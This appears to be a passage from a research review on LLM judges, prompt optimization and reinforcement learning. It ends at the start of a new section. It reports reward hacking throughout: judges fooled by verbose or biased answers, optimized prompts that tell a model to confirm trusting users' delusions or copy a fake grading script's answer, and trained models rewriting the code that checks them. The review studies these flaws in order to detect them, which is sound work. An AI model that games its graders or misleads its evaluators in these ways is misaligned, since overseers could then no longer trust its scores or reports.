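A developer who finds a flaw in a judge will naturally try to fix it by rewriting the rubric. The judge of code quality was too lenient. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory without releasing it, which a human expert scored 1. The field report describes six rounds of work on this judge, each tested on 54 code repositories. The number of exact matches follows from the percentages:

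| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Repositories matched | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for back-end memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed front-end subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
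| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

None of rounds 2 to 5 matched more repositories than the original rubric. Round 6 changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before giving a score. It matched five more repositories than round 5, but only three more than round 1. This result is promising but tentative, because it comes from single runs. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reasoning before scoring helped less when the judge already had detailed criteria.

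Another weakness is that people scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement in the table is with another model's labels.

The tuning also generalized poorly. One version of the judge's prompt reached 80% agreement on a tuning subset of 15 repositories but only 51.9% on the full suite. If the subset was part of the suite and the judge's verdicts on it stayed the same, the judge matched the labels on only 16 of the other 39 repositories, or 41%. Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but if the tuning subset was also the human-labelled group, some of the gap could come from the labelling model's errors.

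Wahi cautions against concluding that rubric changes never work, and there is good evidence that they can. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tuned judges of online-shopping chats on streams of 500 turns with human reference scores. At each update, a stronger model wrote twelve candidate rubrics, and the system kept whichever did best on labelled examples, or the existing rubric if none beat it. On streams that began with low-scoring chats, this cut the judges' typical error by 27–33% relative to the original prompt. When the mix of scores suddenly changed, however, three of the four rubric set-ups did 8–12% worse than the original prompt, and the fourth about matched it. All four recovered after further updates. The rubrics may have adapted partly to the scores that were common when they were tuned, though Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause.

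Clarifying a rubric without human scores as a guide may make judges agree more with each other but not with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, likewise found that prompt design rarely affected accuracy, although detailed prompts made judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient. A stricter judge passes fewer answers, so it may look fixed while still favouring the same vocabulary.

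### What a holdout can detect

The field report's best evidence of real improvement comes from its largest suite, which has 100 cases. The loop used 81 cases for optimization and hid the other 19 from the models that diagnosed failures and wrote edits. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the optimization cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases, and none of the safeguards had to intervene.

These gains amount to nine cases out of 81 and two out of 19. A gain of two cases is small when a repeat run can change the result by one, but the gains are proportionally similar, which is evidence that the optimizer did not merely memorize its training cases.

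Equal gains on both groups do not rule out gaming, because the same scoring procedure graded both. A holdout shows whether a rise in the judge's score carries over to new cases, but not how much of the rise comes from the judge's biases. A prompt applies to every case, so an instruction to open with terms that the judge scores highly would raise scores just as much on contracts the optimizer had never seen. Wahi similarly distinguishes memorized cases, which new inputs can reveal, from shortcuts that work throughout a judge's grading, which take independent evidence of quality to detect.

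*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma-3-12B's own verdicts as its reward in self-play and tested the model on 256 held-out arithmetic word problems before and after one iteration. In the first of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. Two other runs showed similar inflation, and the remaining two showed none. The three inflated runs would have looked like successes if measured only by the judge's pass rate on held-out problems.

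An answer key exposed the problem there, as the precision figure did in the vocabulary case. Testing the outputs on a second judge would have been less reliable. In the first self-play run, a second judge built on a different model, Qwen3-4B, also came to accept more incorrect answers, 61.7% of them, up from 34.5%.

### An earlier experiment with essays

Two years before the field report, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) saw a judge's scores drift away from human scores without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, one model acted as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and they repeated this five times. The study used 23 human-written essays as starting points and four settings for how much of the earlier exchange each role could see. Three trained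 annotators graded each version on the same rubric, without seeing the other drafts.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then rated the revised versions much higher than the annotators did, and its scores stayed high when theirs fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only rubric item on which both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the annotators' scores improved in the later rounds.

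Small edits could be enough to raise the judge's score. For a sample essay about leading a school choral-speaking team, the score for depth rose from 7 to 9 after a revision that mainly swapped in stronger adjectives and added two closing sentences about the lessons of the experience. The next revision left the essay unchanged, but the score for detail fell from 9 to 7, so at least some of the change in scores was noise.

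The inflation depended on the conversation as well as the model. When Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to a fresh copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, without the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge and the annotators was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of past rounds. The vocabulary bias in the contract judge appeared without any shared history. This difference matters for the same-flaw claim because a judge in reinforcement learning usually grades each answer separately, so a policy trained against such a judge cannot exploit a weakness that appears only after several rounds of shared conversation.

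## Law exam prompts tuned to a lenient and a strict judge

One way to check whether a prompt has gamed its judge is to have a different judge grade the same outputs. Elganayni and colleagues did this on a large scale with law-exam questions. They tuned a prompt for each of four language models with each of two judges, then had the other judge grade the answers. All eight tuned prompts also raised scores with the other judge. It is much less clear whether the legal quality of the answers improved.

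### The exam and its two judges

The questions come from *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. It has 2,841 open questions in German and English, each with a professor's reference answer. One question is whether Switzerland's statute on private international law governs an arbitration clause when both parties to the dispute live in Switzerland and only a third party to the contract lives in France. A model's answer relied on the wrong article and never discussed where the parties lived, so the judge gave the answer 0.2 out of 1.

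The judge gets the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It writes an explanation and feedback, then gives a score. Credit is proportional, so an answer that covers two of four sub-points correctly should get about 0.5. Under the judge's instructions, points in the model's answer that aren't in the reference answer should generally lower the score unless the judge is certain that they are correct and relevant.

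Elganayni and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the lenient judge and DeepSeek-V3 as the strict one, and gave both the same instructions. The two judges differ in leniency mostly on weak answers. In Fan and colleagues' results, the lenient judge scored the small model GPT-OSS-20B 12.5 points (out of 100) higher than the strict judge did, but GPT-5 only 1.1 points higher.

Neither judge is a proven substitute for a human grader. Fan and colleagues had three legal experts grade 50 answers, then counted how often each judge came closer than one expert to the average of the other two. The strict judge did so 57% of the time and the lenient judge 53%. Giving every answer a 3 out of 10 would have achieved 51%. Taking the lowest score from these two judges and GPT-4o raised the rate to 71%.

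### How criticism becomes a prompt edit

The search method was ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, designed for classification tasks. In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight. ProTeGi replaces it with a written criticism of the prompt. Each step works as follows:

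1. The system runs the current prompt on 64 examples and collects the wrong answers.
2. A language model reads the prompt and four of the errors, and suggests reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, the model rewrites the prompt to fix the problem.
4. The model paraphrases each rewrite to get more candidates.
5. The system scores the candidates on samples of the data and keeps the best four for the next step.

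In one example, the prompt asked whether a senator's statement was a lie, yes or no, and the model had missed a false claim about small businesses. The criticism was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases. The rewritten prompt mentioned them, but it also asked whether the statement was true, which reversed the meaning of yes and no. Scoring the candidate prompts should eliminate rewrites like this one.

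Rewriting a prompt to fix a single error can also change its task. A prompt for detecting attempts to bypass an AI system's protections had missed a message that asked for child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The rewritten prompt asked for detection of messages about child grooming instead. In Pryzant and colleagues' experiments, test performance peaked after about three steps on all four tasks, and they suggest overfitting as one possible reason.

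Exam answers can be partly right, so Elganayni and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it scored lower than LEXam's original prompt had on the same question. The model that answered the questions also wrote the criticisms and edits. In each of the six rounds, the researchers kept one prompt instead of four. This takes less compute but probably works less well, since keeping only the best prompt did slightly worse on all three tasks where Pryzant and colleagues compared the two approaches.

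The final test used the 2,541 questions that remained after removing the 60 used for feedback and the 240 used for selection. As with Wahi's held-out cases, a gain on these questions can't come from memorization, but it could still come from gaming the judge.

### Gains with both judges

The table gives average scores out of 100 on the test questions.

| Model answering | Graded by | Original prompt | Tuned on the strict judge | Tuned on the lenient judge |
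|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Strict judge | 46.27 | 49.67 | 53.44 |
| | Lenient judge | 51.91 | 54.22 | 57.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | Strict judge | 55.78 | 58.57 | 59.28 |
| | Lenient judge | 60.99 | 61.99 | 65.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict judge | 62.92 | 67.64 | 66.84 |
| | Lenient judge | 64.17 | 67.38 | 70.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | Strict judge | 56.61 | 62.58 | 68.67 |
| | Lenient judge | 63.00 | 68.77 | 69.74 |

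When the judge used for tuning also did the grading, the gains ranged from 2.79 to 6.74 points. Surprisingly, for three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher scores to the prompt tuned on the lenient judge than to the one tuned on the strict judge. The margin was 6.1 points for Qwen3-235B and 3.8 for gpt-oss-20b, but only 0.7 for Qwen3-32B, about one standard error. For gpt-oss-120b, the strict-tuned prompt led by 0.8, also a near-tie. The standard errors don't include variation between searches, since Elganayni and colleagues ran each search only once.

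The search against the strict judge therefore missed up to six points that the judge would have given. Whether those points reflect quality or bias, the gain from one small search is a poor estimate of how far a judge's score can rise. This matters for the severity claim because a stronger optimizer might find a large gain where prompt search found a modest one.

Elganayni and colleagues place more emphasis on an asymmetry. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained 3.50 to 12.06 points with the strict judge, while prompts tuned to the strict judge gained only 1.00 to 5.77 with the lenient one. The judges' scales may explain part of this difference. In Fan and colleagues' results, GPT-5's answers score 37 points higher than GPT-OSS-20B's with the strict judge but only 26 points higher with the lenient one, so the same improvement would probably raise the strict judge's score more. Comparing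 two prompts under the same judge avoids this problem.

### Better answers or a shared bias

Elganayni and colleagues conclude that the tuned prompts encouraged more methodical legal reasoning, despite the word "Exploiting" in their title. This is plausible, because the original prompt had room for improvement. It told the model to cite only from the legal considerations it had identified and, if it found none, to say that no relevant information was available, which is an odd instruction for a closed-book exam. In one case, the original prompt's wording kept the model from the correct answer by limiting which country's law it could apply.

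They also read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains, and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. But these questions are a poor sample for detecting gaming, because they were selected using the judges' own scores and the original answers were notably weak, so almost any competent answer would have been better. All ten new answers were also longer. The judges sometimes remarked on the wordiness but did not deduct points for it.

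The other explanation is that both judges have the same bias. They followed the same instructions, compared answers with the same reference and gave credit by sub-point. A longer answer that mentions more statutes and issues has more chances to match a sub-point. If both judges overlook the irrelevant or mistaken parts, both will overrate the answer.

Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models, including both of the judges used here. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, into a number of effectively independent votes:

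$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

By the same formula, two judges with that correlation are worth about 1.4 independent votes, so the second adds less than half a vote. Kohli's judges weren't grading legal essays, and nobody was optimizing against them. A prompt search might make the problem worse, because it selects whatever raises the score, including errors that judges share.

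The two explanations make the same prediction about a second judge, but they differ on other checks:

| Check | If the answers improved | If the judges share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge with the same instructions and reference answers | Score rises | Score rises |
| Legal experts who do not know which prompt produced which answer | Score rises | Score stays flat or falls |
| The same judges, with answers limited to their original length | Most of the gain remains | Much of the gain disappears, if the bias favours length |
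| Accuracy of the statutes cited | Holds steady or rises | May fall |

Elganayni and colleagues ran only the first check. Without new human grades for the tuned answers, their study cannot show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

One expert could have checked the largest gain in about 20 hours. Fan and colleagues' experts each took about 10 hours to grade 50 answers, and the check would cover old and new answers to 50 questions. If the expert's scores varied as much as the judge's, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of at most about 5.5 points. The check would probably detect the 12-point gain for Qwen3-235B, but detecting a 3-point gain would need a much larger sample.

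The check should also cover several areas of law, because a judge that experts have validated in one area may be unreliable in another. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with expert graders on German students' law exam answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model reached 0.91 on 16 public-law answers but only 0.60 on 71 criminal-law answers, even with a sample solution and a rubric.

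### Permissive and restrictive feedback

Elganayni and colleagues attribute the transfer results to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge mostly criticized answers for including things they should have left out. The resulting prompts are full of restrictions, such as "Exclude unmentioned factual elements" and an instruction to cite only sources that the question mentions or inherently requires. The lenient judge mostly criticized omissions, which led to more flexible prompts. One has the model identify the type of question and choose a structure to match, while another lets it omit sections the question does not need. On their account, a lenient judge accepts a wider range of good answers, including those a strict judge would want, so the search finds advice that works more generally.

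The strict-tuned prompts also contain details of individual cases, much like the child-grooming rewrite. The Qwen3-32B prompt includes a rule about the taxation of general partnerships. The Qwen3-235B prompt includes a warning not to turn to other provisions when a case points to defamation under Article 303 of the Criminal Code. That detail is also wrong, since Article 303 of the Swiss code covers false accusation, and defamation comes under Articles 173 and 174. The prompt still raised the strict judge's score by six points, though one bad example probably affected few of the 2,541 questions.

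The contrast is less clear in the full prompts. The lenient-tuned prompt for Qwen3-32B also contains advice left over from particular cases, including a suggestion to combine copyright law with data-protection law and a note on the duties of notaries. The strict-tuned prompt for gpt-oss-120b sorts questions by type and sets out a general structure for answers, much like the lenient-tuned prompts that Elganayni and colleagues praise. It is also the only strict-tuned prompt that the strict judge scored above its lenient-tuned counterpart. General advice may transfer well whichever judge was used to tune the prompt. The two judges also differ in size and developer, so a comparison of two judges and eight prompts cannot show that leniency made the difference.

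### What a transfer test can establish

If a gain disappears with a second judge, the prompt has probably fitted something peculiar to the first, although the second judge may be too inaccurate to detect a real improvement, or its scale may compress one. A gain that survives is weaker evidence of real improvement, since it rules out only biases that the second judge lacks. This problem also arises in training, where Liu and colleagues produced a policy whose exploit carried over to other judges. A transfer test is most informative when the second grader works differently from the first, for example by checking every citation against the statute book.

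Tuning against several judges at once produced little gain here. Elganayni and colleagues tuned one prompt for Qwen3-32B on an ensemble that used the lowest of the judges' scores. The prompt gained 0.79 points on the ensemble's score and 0.99 with the lenient judge, but lost 0.78 with the strict one. They attribute this to conflicting feedback. Yet the prompt tuned on the lenient judge alone had raised the same model's score by 4.20 points with that judge and 3.50 with the strict one. It would probably have raised the ensemble's score too, but the ensemble search failed to find a prompt like it. This counts against the all-clear claim, because a developer who saw only the ensemble result could easily have concluded that the ensemble's score was hard to raise.

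## Prompt optimization and reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards

Neither the contract-review loop nor the law-exam search had a matching training run, so nobody knows whether a policy trained against those judges would have exploited the same weaknesses. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran prompt search and reinforcement learning on the same three rewards, each with a loophole they had deliberately built in. Both methods exploited the loopholes, but for two of the three rewards, no prompt scored as high as the trained model.

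### How GEPA picks a prompt to improve

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), Agrawal and colleagues' method of rewriting instructions in the light of written feedback. GEPA differs from simpler searches mainly in how it chooses which instruction to rewrite. It records the best-scoring candidate on each validation task, drops every candidate that is never the best, and picks at random among the rest. A candidate that leads on more tasks has a higher chance of selection. With invented scores for three candidates, the rule works like this:

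| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 3 in 4 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | None |
| R | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1 in 4 |

R has the worst average but may contain a useful idea about tasks like the fourth, so GEPA sometimes builds on it. A search that always rewrote the best candidate would rewrite only P. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average.

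On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the best four. The law-exam search kept one prompt per round, so GEPA might have raised those judges' scores further. The rule could also help a search game a judge, because a trick that works on only one kind of question can survive long enough for later rewrites to extend it.

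In Biddulph and Carroll's version, one model, the executor, attempts the tasks. A second model, the optimizer, rewrites the system prompt, the standing instruction that the executor receives with every task.

### Three loopholes

The first environment uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Half the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer if there is a hint, and to the correct answer otherwise. A fixed rule can calculate this reward.

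In the second environment, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles are tracking them. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow AI advice without question, while others check it with professionals. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users and correcting the sceptical ones. The replies are free text, so scoring them presumably requires a language model. But a perfectly accurate grader would still reward the bad behaviour, because the flaw is in the criterion.

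The third environment does depend on a learned evaluator's weakness. The model builds a chain of words linked by common phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL and DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"), and then has to criticize its own links. A language-model grader reads both the chain and the criticism, and any flaw the model mentions can lead the grader to reject a link. The model therefore scores higher by insisting that every link is sound, even though this doesn't improve the chain. Some of the rejections may be deserved, since honest criticism can help a grader notice a weak link.

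Only the word-chain environment involves judge gaming in the strict sense. The other two environments show how the optimizers respond when the reward favors the wrong behavior, which is useful evidence about the optimizers but not about judges.

### What the prompts and the trained models gave away

One optimized prompt for the second environment contained the whole exploit. Its instructions were to search the notes for signs of trust or scepticism. If the user consulted doctors or lawyers, the executor should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction. If the user followed advice "as-is", the executor should confirm the suspicion and cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. The prompt also had many style rules, such as using a lot of bold text. Biddulph and Carroll used an automatic method to delete instructions that did not contribute to the reward, which removed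 the style rules and kept the instructions for sorting users.

In all three environments, most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation also described the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll looked for similar descriptions in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, of trained models that exploited the reward about as often. The exploit appeared less consistently there than in the prompts. In the second environment, the trained models' reasoning sometimes expressed disbelief in the user's idea, but it very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

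The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first. They note that cheating on coding tasks usually takes planning, which makes it easier to find in the chain of thought. Their summary reports the direction of these results but no rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The successful searches show that GEPA can find a loophole of this kind and describe it in plain English, which developers would need if they wanted to use prompt search as a test. The searches add little evidence that such loopholes exist, because Biddulph and Carroll already knew that these ones were there.

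The results supported the claim that prompt search and training exploit the same flaw, but the test was easy. Each reward had one prominent loophole, so two competent optimizers were both likely to find it. A judge with ten weaknesses would be a harder test, because prompt search and training could each find a different one.

The trained models earned higher reward in two environments, which is evidence that training leads to more severe gaming than prompt optimization does. The evidence would be stronger if the extra reward clearly came from the loophole, but some of it could have come from legitimate behaviour that also earned reward, such as suggesting that a sceptical user talk to a human.

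### How a search can miss a flaw

An early version of Biddulph and Carroll's word-chain task is direct evidence against the claim that a grader is sound if the optimized prompt shows no signs of gaming. The task asked the executor model to judge its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the executor often wrote no criticism at all, even before any optimization. Because the executor already benefited from the loophole, the optimized prompt didn't have to mention it. A developer who read that prompt for signs of gaming could have concluded that the grader was sound.

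Prompt search reveals changes from the starting behaviour, so it can miss an exploit that is already common. Training can still reinforce such an exploit, and how often a policy already shows a behaviour separately affects what training amplifies. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the task by requiring the model to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They suggest that measuring whether a real training environment encourages exploitation may require a model that does not already exploit it. Checking the starting model's answers against a gold score would also help, because it can reveal a gap between the proxy and gold scores before the search begins.

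A search can also fail for ordinary reasons. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. GEPA could likewise miss a flaw in a judge. The result also depends on the model that follows the prompts. In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a privacy task did better than another optimizer's on GPT-4.1 Mini, the model used in the search, but worse on Qwen3.5-9B (90.5% against 95.9%). To learn about a training run, a developer should therefore search with the model the run will start from.

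Biddulph and Carroll also raise the possibility that some strategies are hard to express in words. A trained model could learn a subtle preference in rhythm or word choice that no short instruction would reproduce. This might be why prompts received less reward than training in two environments, but a weak prompt search would produce the same shortfall. On the Letters List task in *GFlowPO* (2026), GEPA's prompt reached 77.0% accuracy while another optimizer's prompt reached 95.3%, so GEPA had failed to find a better strategy that a prompt could express.

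### Deleting the exploit

An exploit written in a prompt can be deleted, which is much harder to do with one stored in weights. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the instructions that described the exploit and leave the rest. This generally lowered the proxy reward and the rate of exploitation and raised the true reward. In the second environment, it removed the instructions to validate delusions and left only the advice to cite the lack of scientific evidence, explain the belief through psychology or stress, and recommend professional help such as therapy.

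Deleting a sentence from the prompt can also show whether that sentence was gaming the judge. If the judge's score falls and the gold score rises, it was. This test would have helped in the contract-review case, where it remained unclear how much of the gain was deserved. The test needs the gold score because deleting a useful instruction also lowers the judge's score.

The cleaned prompts sometimes still caused exploitation. In the multiple-choice environment, some hints took the form of a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt describing the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the executor copy the script's answer more often, without mentioning copying. In the second environment, an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor support users' suspicions with pseudoscience. Examples of the exploit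 had a similar effect when they stayed in the prompt after the explanation was removed. In these cases, exploitation was still lower than with the full prompt.

Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful human reader could probably spot such leftovers. An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics while keeping all the information needed for the task. The prompt it found added a few pieces of trivia, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. A reader could not have predicted this from the prompt, so prompts have to be tested as well as read. The experiment does not show that ordinary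 searches often produce such effects, because this search was looking for a harmful prompt.

An exploit learned in training can also depend on a sentence in the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by rewriting the code that checked its answer. During training, a sentence in the prompt described this loophole, and the models used it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence at test time, the cheating almost disappeared. Removing such a sentence may therefore help stop an exploit, but a developer who starts training from an optimized prompt that contains an exploit, then tests the model without that prompt, could miss the cheating.

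### Learning from a model that has already trained

In the environments where GEPA fell short of training, Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimizer sample outputs from a model trained on the same reward. This helped even when they withheld the trained model's chain of thought. The optimizer only had to describe a successful strategy it could see, which is easier than inventing one.

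The improved prompts could always have been put into words, so at least part of GEPA's shortfall came from its search. The remaining gap could be due to either the search or the limits of language.

This method is useful for explaining what a model has learned. A developer could express a trained model's behaviour as a readable prompt, check the prompt for exploits and fix the reward before training the next model. For the word-chain task, Biddulph and Carroll suggest filtering the model's commentary out of the response so that it cannot bias the grader.

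But the method extracts the prompt from a model that has already been trained, so it cannot show that prompt optimization predicts which flaws training will exploit. The prompt and the policy agree partly because the prompt was copied from the policy's behavior. A developer could test whether the method can predict exploits by briefly training a small model, extracting a prompt from its outputs and checking whether a larger model later learns the same exploit. Biddulph and Carroll did not try this.

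### Whether prompt search is the weaker optimizer

Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat GRPO on five of six tasks with Qwen3 8B, using far fewer graded attempts. This result appears to contradict the severity claim's assumption that reinforcement learning is the stronger optimizer. GEPA's lead varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
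| Fact verification (HoVer) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| Privacy-aware delegation (PUPA) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |

GEPA scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on average. It matched GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 attempts, depending on the task. Its lead was largest on the two document-search tasks, where a sentence of advice about what to look for next can help with almost every question. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where such advice probably helps less.

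The GRPO runs look weak, however. After 24,000 attempts, the score on HotpotQA had risen by one point and the score on IFBench had fallen by one. Agrawal and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, though they got a similar result when they trained all the model's weights. Lyu and colleagues' judge-training run used more than three times as many graded answers. The table is good evidence that prompt search learns faster when attempts are limited, but it does not show how much training can improve scores.

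With longer training, reinforcement learning usually overtakes prompt optimization. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps or until progress stopped, and concluded that prompt optimization alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. Agrawal, who also worked on GEPA, is one of the paper's three joint first authors, so this conclusion does not come from a rival group. Wahi cites a comparison by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO, though GRPO did better on some tasks.

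Tiwari and colleagues also alternated the two methods, using GEPA to improve a set of prompts and then training the model under those prompts. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated that the combination would level off at 47.4% on predicting the output of code, 49.2% on mathematics and 25.0% on hard fact verification, compared with 43.0%, 46.4% and 17.3% for training alone. A developer who trains a policy with an optimized prompt may therefore put more optimization pressure on a judge than either method would alone. These three tasks have checkable answers, so the results show how strong the optimizers are but not how much they would game a judge.

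*Simplicity is Enough* describes a simpler optimizer than GEPA that stayed competitive with it while using 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer graded attempts. So if one prompt search finds no flaw in a reward, a better one might still find one with the same number of graded attempts.

The stronger optimizer does not always do more damage. Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a method can produce from those its search finds. If training can produce every behaviour that a prompt can, the worst gaming possible through training is at least as bad as the worst possible through prompts, but training may never find it.

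Wahi illustrates the role of the flaw itself with a made-up policy that has five possible outputs. Their probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One grader overrates the two rarest outputs, both of them poor. Another grader gives the worthless but most common output a score of 0.9. A flexible optimizer, which stands in for training, can shift probability among the outputs in any way. A restricted optimizer, which stands in for a prompt, can only make outputs at one end of the list more likely and those at the other end less likely, up to a limit. The true quality after each optimizer has applied its full pressure follows from these numbers:

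| | Grader overrates rare outputs | Grader overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Flexible optimizer | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Restricted optimizer | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| Best-of-4,096 sampling | 0.100 | 0.000 |

The restricted optimizer is safer when the flaw lies in rare outputs, because it cannot concentrate on them. When the flaw is in the most common output, it does slightly more damage than the flexible optimizer, even though it reaches a lower score from the grader (0.870 against 0.895). The flexible optimizer keeps some probability on the best output, which the second grader also scores highly, while the restricted optimizer has to give that output up. Wahi does not claim that real prompts behave like this simple family, but the example shows that the severity claim depends on where a judge's flaw lies as well as on the optimizer.

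### Planted loopholes and real ones

All three of Biddulph and Carroll's environments reward exploitation by design. This may make prompt search look better than it would against an ordinary judge, because a large, consistent loophole is easy to notice in a batch of graded examples. It may also make prompt search and reinforcement learning look more alike.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both points in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, because they compared planted loopholes with real ones. Of the 72 simulated rule systems they built, 32 reproduce real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 move those same loopholes to invented worlds. A policy reads the rules and writes a plan to score well under them, without being told to look for loopholes. A language model translates the plan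 into actions and calculates the outcome from fixed rules. Each time the policy exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, so the policy has to find another.

Four methods had the same number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each one found:

| Method | Real loopholes | Planted loopholes | Planted, in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
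| Evolutionary search (EvoPrompt) | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Sampling many plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |

Reinforcement learning led by 7.5 points on the real loopholes. It roughly tied with evolutionary search on the planted ones and fell well behind two of the other methods in the invented worlds. Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the rules. Real regulations contain several interacting weaknesses, so a policy can keep finding new ones, while the other systems have little left to exploit once it has found the planted loophole. If judges also have several interacting weaknesses, experiments with planted flaws will understate the advantage of reinforcement learning.

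Policies trained only on the real regulations later found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than policies trained directly on those loopholes. They also found more than every method in the table.

The methods can differ much more in how severely they exploit loopholes than in how many they exploit. In a simulation of social-media engagement, repeated prompting reached a top score of 720, while reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as high. That ratio probably exaggerates the usual gap, because it comes from a single environment and repeated prompting was the weakest method on real loopholes.

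This experiment is also only indirect evidence about judges. The policies mostly exploited gaps in the written rules, and Liu, Mou and colleagues found that a policy could not reliably predict which of two plans the scoring model would prefer. EvoPrompt combines and alters candidate prompts but, unlike GEPA, doesn't diagnose failures in writing, so GEPA might have done better. Biddulph and Carroll's word chains are the closest of these environments to a real judge with a weakness of its own, though they too designed the task to bring out that weakness.

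## Predicting which judge flaw a policy exploits first

Unlike Biddulph and Carroll's rewards, ordinary judges have many flaws, so the same-flaw claim depends on which flaw a policy exploits first. Lyu and colleagues could usually predict this before training.

### A judge that failed its tests but survived training

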